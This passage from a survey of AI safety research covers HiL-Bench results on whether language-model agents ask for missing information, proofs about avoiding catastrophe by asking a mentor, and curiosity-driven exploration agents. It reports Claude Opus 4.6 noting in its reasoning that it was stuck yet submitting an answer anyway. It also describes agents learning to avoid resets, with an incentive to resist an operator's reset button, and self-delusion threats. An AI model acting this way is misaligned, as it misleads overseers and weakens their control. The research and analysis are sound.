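Agents built on language models can ask questions in words, and many coding assistants have a tool for this. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models use such a tool when they should. The benchmark has 150 software problems and 150 database problems. In each problem, human annotators planted three to five gaps by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a problem might call for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor race without defining "quick".

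The agent can ask about anything. If its question concerns one of the planted gaps, a separate language model supplies the missing information. Otherwise, that model replies that the question is irrelevant. The agent has to fill every gap to solve the problem and is very unlikely to succeed by guessing.

The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for missing information. It also gives the percentage of gaps that each model asked about.

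| Model | Database: full information | Database: had to ask | Database: gaps found | Software: full information | Software: had to ask | Software: gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 |

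Even the models that asked about most of the gaps usually failed, because missing just one spoils the result. If a model had an independent 61 per cent chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find all four in about 14 per cent of single attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36 per cent of the time.

The benchmark also penalises unnecessary questions. Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the model asks about. The main score, Ask-F1, is

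$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of 8 per cent, so it scores 14.5 per cent. The four models' precision ranged from 26 to 57 per cent, so many of their questions were irrelevant. They also missed many of the gaps.

Most gaps become apparent only during the work, so an agent can't solve the problem by asking everything at the start. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions but not explore the database, it found 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could explore. An agent therefore has to notice gaps as it works, before it makes an assumption.

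The two GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief without detecting any gap in their knowledge, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the problem and carried on anyway. In 45 per cent of the cases that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer. A language model can therefore notice that it is uncertain without asking for help, whereas a threshold rule makes the request automatic.

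The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. If a problem has four gaps, finding each one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of finding a new gap. Training improved precision, recall and the number of problems solved. Training only on database problems also improved results on software problems, and vice versa.

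This is encouraging because it suggests that asking for help is partly a general skill. But the reward depends on a list of gaps that people planted and checked, so it cannot directly reward a question about a danger nobody has thought of.

The models in HiL-Bench date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask more readily. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 tasks in which a client gives incomplete requirements for new software. It scores how well each agent establishes the requirements and whether its software passes every test. The agents finish asking for clarification before this evaluation begins, so SWE-Clar mainly tests how well they gather information in advance. HiL-Bench is closer to the problem of a robot or research agent that meets something unexpected halfway through a task.

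### Avoiding the first catastrophe

Benjamin Plaut, who worked on both the CoinRun and YRC-Bench studies, has also studied when asking for help can provably prevent disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. At each of $T$ steps the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$. The chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, if none has happened yet, is $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$. The agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own:

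$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink to zero. That isn't enough here, because an agent that takes a one-in-a-million risk at each of a million steps has a tiny average risk but a 63 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret to approach zero as $T$ grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

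The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. They assume local generalization, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If $x$ and $x'$ are two situations, each described by $n$ numbers, and $L$ is a constant, then

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

For example, suppose a doctor decides that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray needs no treatment. If $L$ is 0.1 per millimetre, making the same decision for a 3.1 mm spot changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.01.

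This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent whose query rate falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would have avoided. In a simplified version of their construction, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In every section, one action is safe and the other has, on average, a one in 40,000 chance of catastrophe. The agent can't use advice about one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

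An agent that faces a million such situations but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It takes the risky action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would always have been safe. More questions would solve this case, but in the proof, a longer run can always have more sections than the agent has questions.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One such class contains every policy of the form "treat any spot wider than a certain cut-off". If the doctor treats a 5 mm spot but not a 3 mm one, the agent knows what to do with every spot outside that gap. The proof measures the complexity of the class by its VC dimension $d$, which is 1 in this example. It also requires the situations to be spread out enough that no set of them is more than $1/\sigma$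 times as likely as it is under a fixed baseline distribution. An alternative version drops this requirement but needs an even simpler class.

### How often the agent has to ask

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a more general version of the algorithm. A standard learner predicts what the mentor would do and checks its predictions with occasional random questions. Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for the nearest earlier case in which the mentor took the same action, and asks for help if that case is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away.

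The random questions keep the number of wrong predictions low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one to $L\varepsilon$. For $n=1$ and a million steps, the paper's settings call for about 32,000 random questions and $\varepsilon=0.001$. Leaving aside a factor for the complexity of the policy class, the learner then makes about 32 wrong predictions. Each adds at most $0.001L$ to the risk, so the total is about $0.03L$. In general, up to constant factors,

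$$\text{extra risk}\ \lesssim\ L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\frac{1}{\sigma}\right),$$

$$\text{queries}\ \lesssim\ T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d+\frac{1}{\sigma}+D^{n}\right),$$

where the extra risk is the sum, over all steps, of how much less safe the agent's action is than the mentor's, and $D$ is the largest distance between two situations that the agent meets. The 2024 algorithm makes a different trade. With $n=1$ and a million steps, its bound on risk contains a factor of 1 per cent and its bound on the query rate a factor of 10 per cent, whereas both factors are about 3 per cent in the later version.

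The extra risk and the share of steps with a query both depend on the factor $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table gives this factor's value after a million steps and the number of steps needed for it to fall to 1 per cent.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation ($n$) | Factor after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent | $10^{8}$ |
| 10 | 53 per cent | $10^{44}$ |
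| 100 | 93 per cent | $10^{404}$ |

The bound weakens so quickly because familiar cases have to cover the whole space of situations. If each case covers a distance of 0.1, about ten cases cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length needs about $10^{10}$. A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so the guarantee is useful only if a much shorter description captures everything that matters for safety.

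The agent does not need to know this description, but it must measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggested that an existing anomaly detector could measure this distance. The detectors in CoinRun show that this may be hard, because the coin covers only a few pixels and moving it barely changes the image, even though it changes which action is right.

Computing time is another obstacle. The 2024 algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation to the mentor's class. With $n=1$, $d=10$ and a million steps, the approximation may contain about $10^{56}$ policies. Classes of neural networks are typically far more complex, so an engineer would have to replace this part of the algorithm with ordinary training, and the proof would no longer apply.

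### Comparison with the pessimistic agent

The pessimistic agent's precedent theorem applies at every step, but the proofs that the agent matches its mentor and rarely defers apply only in the limit. Plaut proves bounds on how quickly the risk and the number of questions fall. Ebtekar and Cohen's later threshold agent also has a rate, but it needs a prior over all programs.

The pessimistic agent only has to do as well as its mentor could from wherever the agent has ended up. But in their main result, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the original starting point. A robot that fell into a ravine would therefore fail the test if the mentor would have avoided the ravine. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step goes to zero, even when there are infinitely many situations and some mistakes are irreversible.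 To their knowledge, this is the first such result.

Cohen and Hutter's agent needs realizability and an exact posterior. Plaut's agents need no world-model and never observe how dangerous an action was. But they have to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and similar situations have to call for similar actions. If β is high enough, the pessimistic agent can avoid a simple unprecedented event even if it looks almost the same as a safe one. Plaut's agents would treat that situation as familiar and act.

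### Slow, tired and mistaken mentors

None of these experiments used a human mentor. In CoinRun and YRC-Bench, a program took over immediately and gave control back after as little as one step, which a person could hardly do. A car at 100 km/h travels about 56 metres in two seconds, so a driver who needs that long to understand the situation may be too late even if the car asks for help before making a mistake. Random asking would be especially impractical on the road, because it would hand over control for isolated moments without warning.

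An engineer could make the agent ask earlier or stop while it waits for the expert, but stopping is not always safe. *EnsembleDAgger* avoids this delay by having the expert supply an action at every step. The expert must then stay alert the whole time, which removes much of the benefit of an autonomous agent.

Even a low query rate can mean a lot of work. In the most favourable case in the table above, the agent asks for help on about 3 per cent of a million steps, which is roughly 32,000 questions. At ten seconds each, a person would need 88 hours to answer them. With $n=10$, they would need nearly 1,500 hours. Danesh and colleagues warn that frequent requests could strain human operators. They also note that their benchmark applies a fixed penalty for asking, whereas the real burden may change with time and circumstances. A person who can easily answer ten questions in an hour may become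 careless after hundreds.

The theory allows for a mentor who is not the best possible, since it compares the agent with whatever the mentor would do. But it assumes that the mentor has a fixed policy and always gives the same answer in the same situation, and tired people don't always do that. The proof therefore does not cover a mistake that the mentor would not normally make, such as wrongly approving an action late at night. The agent stores that answer and may repeat the action in every similar situation without asking again.

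The same problem affects the pessimistic agent, because its guarantee covers an event only until the mentor causes it. Asking more often helps the agent avoid mistakes caused by ignorance, but it also gives the mentor more chances to make a mistake. If a mentor makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 decisions, the chance of at least one in 32,000 requests is about 27 per cent.

A second mentor could check the most important answers, though this adds expense and delay. As Plaut and colleagues describe it, Kosoy's 2019 result shows that an agent can eventually do better than an imperfect mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build a system if no such mentor exists.

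## Have deep knowledge-seeking agents been built, and are they safe?

Researchers have built neural-network agents that explore to gain information, and have trained some of them only to do that. These agents learn useful things in simulations and on a real robot arm, and the better ones do not get stuck on random noise. Knowledge seeking first looked safe because of the claim that such an agent will not corrupt its own observations, but nobody appears to have tested that claim in a deep agent.

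### Measuring information with a neural network

KL-KSA, the ideal information seeker, plans over its whole lifetime and compares the predictions of all its world-models. A neural network has no such list of models, so researchers choose a quantity that roughly tracks information gain, give it to the agent as a reward at each step, and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find behaviour that gets high reward.

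Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, used a Bayesian neural network that predicts the next state of the world and has an independent bell curve for each of its weights. After each step they calculate how far the new observation would move these curves, and add the result to the task reward $r$:

$$r'=r+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{old}}).$$

$q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ are the curves before and after the observation, and $\eta$ sets how much the agent explores. If an observation moves one weight's curve from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, that weight contributes 0.17 nats. An observation that changes none of the curves contributes nothing, even if it looks random.

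VIME departs from the ideal in three ways. KL-KSA calculates how much it expects to learn before it acts, whereas VIME gets its bonus only after seeing the result. Independent bell curves can also give very inaccurate estimates for unfamiliar inputs, as they did when the delivery robot considered ice in daylight. Finally, Houthooft and colleagues divide each bonus by a typical recent value, so an ordinary step earns a bonus of about 1 whether the agent is learning a lot or almost nothing.

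Agents with VIME still usually succeeded on three simulated tasks that give no reward until the agent succeeds, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never did. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) later replaced VIME's network with one that approximates the posterior better. Exploration improved on all three tasks the paper tested, which suggests that the quality of the approximation matters in practice.

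A simpler method uses an ensemble. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five networks to predict what the agent would observe next. Each network also saw a different random sample of the data. The agent's reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ is the variance of their predictions,

$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\lVert f_k(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\right\rVert^2,$$

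where $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar f$ is the average prediction and $K$ is the number of networks. This formula does not contain the next observation, so the agent can evaluate an action without taking it.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which uses this property to plan. The agent learns a world-model from camera images, imagines sequences of actions inside that model, and trains its policy to reach places where the five networks would disagree. Sekar and colleagues justify this with the formula that also defines KL-KSA's goal, in which information gain is total uncertainty minus the part due to randomness. They model randomness as equal everywhere, so that part is constant. Maximising information gain then means maximising total uncertainty, which the variance of the networks' predictions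 approximates.

The assumption of equal randomness can mislead the agent. Suppose the networks' predictions differ with a variance of 1 for each of two instruments, but the noise in the readings has a variance of 1 on one instrument and 100 on the other. A reading from the less noisy instrument carries about 70 times as much information, but $D$ is the same for both.

An agent with a small ensemble also has little information to gain by its own measure. With five networks, it is in effect trying to find out which of the five is right, and the answer gives it at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits. An ideal agent that gives the true model a prior weight of one in a million can gain about 20 bits.

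### The noisy television

The oldest form of artificial curiosity rewards an agent for its prediction errors. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), researchers knew by 1991 that this fails in a random environment. The usual example is an agent that never stops watching a television that shows random images, because it can never learn to predict them.

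Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain the failure in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* in terms that match the theory of universal agents. Even with a perfect model, the agent's expected reward equals the entropy of what happens next. Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agent also maximised entropy, and in Aslanides's experiments such agents got stuck on a noisy tile.

To test this in a deep agent, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent received a curiosity bonus and a reward for reaching the last room. The television drastically slowed learning, but some agents eventually learned to reach the last room reliably. It therefore distracted them less than the theory of entropy seekers would suggest, perhaps because they were also rewarded for reaching that room.

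The table compares four measures of what an agent might gain by reading a number from a screen. The squared error is for a network that predicts 5, and the disagreement is for an ensemble in which half the members have learned each possibility.

| Screen | Entropy | Information gain | Squared error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows 0 or 10 at random, and the agent knows this | 1 bit | 0 bits | 25 | 0 |
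| Always shows the same number, equally likely to be 0 or 10 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 25 | 25 |
| Either always shows 5, or shows 0 or 10 at random | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 12.5 | 0 |

In the first row, entropy and prediction error stay high although there is nothing to learn. Disagreement is zero because every network ends up predicting the average, 5. The third row shows a weakness of disagreement. One look would tell the agent which kind of screen it has, but both kinds have the same average, so the networks' predictions agree and the agent does not look.

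Experiments mostly confirm the advantage in the first row. Pathak and colleagues used images of handwritten digits in which a 0 was always followed by a 0, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples, disagreement fell almost to zero for both digits, but prediction error stayed high after a 1. Their agent also did better than one driven by prediction error in the maze with the television. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

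Both agents in that maze also had a task reward. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test without a task reward. In three kinds of simulated maze with a noisy television, methods without an ensemble almost stopped succeeding, while Plan2Explore and their own ensemble method kept succeeding throughout training.

However, the networks' disagreement takes time to disappear. After 100 observations of the random screen in the first row, each network's estimate of the average still has a variance of about 0.25. If each television channel had its own kind of noise, the networks would have to learn each channel's average separately, and the agent could spend a long time changing channels.

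### Information as a bonus

Most of these systems add information gain to a task reward, which gives people a way to tell the agent what to do but also restores a reward that it might seize. The difficulty for engineers is how much weight to give each part. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, train a policy $\pi$ to maximise the average of

$$Q(s,a)-\alpha_1\log\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha_2\sum_j\log\left(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2(s,a)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

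$Q$ is the estimated value of the action, and the second term encourages varied actions. The third is an upper bound on information gain, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the ensemble's disagreement about the $j$th quantity it predicts and $\sigma^2$ is the variance due to noise. The algorithm raises $\alpha_2$ when the current policy seeks less information than a slowly updated copy of itself, which sets a minimum for exploration but no maximum.

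Sukhija and colleagues tested the method on standard simulated robots. Competing methods matched it on some tasks but failed on others. The method solved a pendulum task within 10,000 steps, even though they penalised large movements to make exploration harder. On a simulated humanoid, it did better overall than the same algorithm without the information bonus, though it learned to stand slightly more slowly. It also achieved the highest scores they knew of, among methods that do not plan with a world-model, for teaching a humanoid to stand, walk and run from images.

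Later work has mostly refined the bonus or found new uses for it. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates information gain with an explicit formula, so it doesn't need to train extra networks to estimate uncertainty. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a world model's curiosity signal to guide a robot towards images that will improve its vision.

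Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that information-gain bonuses fade to zero once the agent is certain enough about how its environment works. But an agent can be certain and wrong, as the button agent was when the true probability was missing from its list. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) notes that information and disagreement bonuses still drive exploration in deep reinforcement learning without any guarantee on how much reward the agent loses while exploring.

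### Agents that receive no task reward

Several deep agents come closer to a true knowledge seeker because their designers gave them no task reward while they explored.

| Agent | Where it explored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues' disagreement agent | Atari games and a real robot arm | Scored as well as other curiosity methods or slightly better on most games; the arm learned to touch and push objects |
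| Plan2Explore | 20 simulated control tasks, seen through a camera | Learned a world-model that could later be used for tasks it had never practised |
| CIG | 12 maze and control tasks, some with noisy televisions | Performed among the best methods on every task |

Pathak and colleagues' robot arm learned to interact with three objects on a table in fewer than 1,000 attempts. It made contact with objects it had never seen about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random movements and 1 per cent for an agent that sought prediction errors.

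Plan2Explore received a reward function only after it had finished exploring. It then trained a new policy entirely inside its world-model, and this policy did almost as well as Dreamer, an agent that had received the reward throughout training. Plan2Explore's data were also good enough to teach a simulated cheetah to run forwards, run backwards and flip, whereas a Dreamer agent that had learned to make the cheetah run forwards could not use its data for the other two tasks.

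Plan2Explore scores every imagined step separately, so a plan that visits the same mystery 15 times gets credit for it 15 times. An ideal agent would expect to learn less on each visit. CIG, short for Conditional Information Gain, corrects this with the reward

$$r_t=\log(D_t+N-R_t),$$

where $D_t$ is the disagreement at step $t$, $N$ is an estimate of the noise, and $R_t$ is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps of the same plan already account for. If $D_t$ is 4 and $N$ is 1, the first visit earns 1.61 and an identical second visit earns 0.59, while a visit to an unrelated mystery would earn another 1.61. In one maze with many rooms, CIG succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. In another, a method that simply seeks varied situations succeeded about twice as often as CIG.

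None of this shows that the agents explore safely, because a simulation restarts after a disaster and a person put new objects in front of the robot arm when it ran out. The pessimistic methods described earlier subtract an ensemble's disagreement from an action's value, whereas these agents add it. A pessimistic agent therefore has reason to avoid an untried step over a cliff, while a knowledge-seeking agent has reason to try it unless it can already predict that the fall would end its learning.

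Burda and colleagues saw a mild form of self-preservation in agents rewarded only for prediction error. They ran the agents in 54 environments without the signal that marks the end of a game, so death was just another event. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Ring and Orseau had expected a knowledge seeker to resist changes to its program for a similar reason. These agents had no concept of an operator, but the same incentive would apply to an operator's reset button.

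In the same study, an agent that controlled both sides in Pong learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the game software malfunctioned. The background began to change colour at random and the game stopped responding to the agent's actions. As far as anyone can tell, the agent had not aimed for this, but the malfunction shows that open-ended exploration can break the system that supplies an agent's observations.

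### The missing test of the delusion box

No published experiment appears to have tested Ring and Orseau's claim by giving a deep knowledge-seeking agent a delusion box, which lets an agent replace its observations with ones it has chosen. The noisy television is not such a test, because it adds randomness to only one part of what the agent sees. Aslanides demonstrated self-delusion in AIXIjs, but the agent was a reward maximiser and did not use a neural network.

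The claim may also be less likely to hold for a deep agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the claim assumes a box that cannot produce true randomness and a world that the agent cannot yet predict. An information seeker should lose interest in true randomness, but a box could also run a program whose output only looks random. A deep agent that chose such a program might never learn to predict its output, and Burda and colleagues warn that a weak learning algorithm can make a predictable world as distracting as a random one. Only an experiment can show whether the networks in an ensemble would all settle on the average, so that their disagreement fades, or would each memorise different fragments and keep disagreeing.

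*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) treats the box as a simple function on the agent's observations, which is easy to add to an existing maze. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Put a control panel near the start of a large maze. Its settings leave the agent's view unchanged, blank it, replay old images, scramble it by a fixed rule, or replace it with images that are random or only look random.
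2. Train Plan2Explore and CIG agents there without a task reward. For comparison, train one agent on prediction error and another on a reward that the panel can fake.
3. Train the same agents in an identical maze where the panel does nothing.
4. Record how often each agent alters its view late in training, and test how well its world-model predicts the real rooms.

The claim would fail if a knowledge seeker kept returning to an altered view while much of the maze remained unexplored. Using the panel a few times would not count as failure, because even an ideal agent has to learn what the panel does. The agent with the fakeable reward should get stuck. If it did not, the panel would probably be too hard to find or use for the test to be informative.

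A harsher version would include a setting that blinds the agent permanently. An ideal knowledge seeker avoids traps like this if it can foresee them. But Plan2Explore and CIG simulate only short sequences, about 15 steps in CIG's case, and rely on a learned estimate for everything after that. They would have to predict how much less they would learn once blind, without ever having been blind.

The experimenters would also need more runs than usual. Sekar and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and Joseph and colleagues five times. If an agent did not corrupt its inputs in any of five runs, it could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be one that corrupts them in up to 45 per cent of runs. Lowering that limit to below 5 per cent would take 59 runs without a failure.
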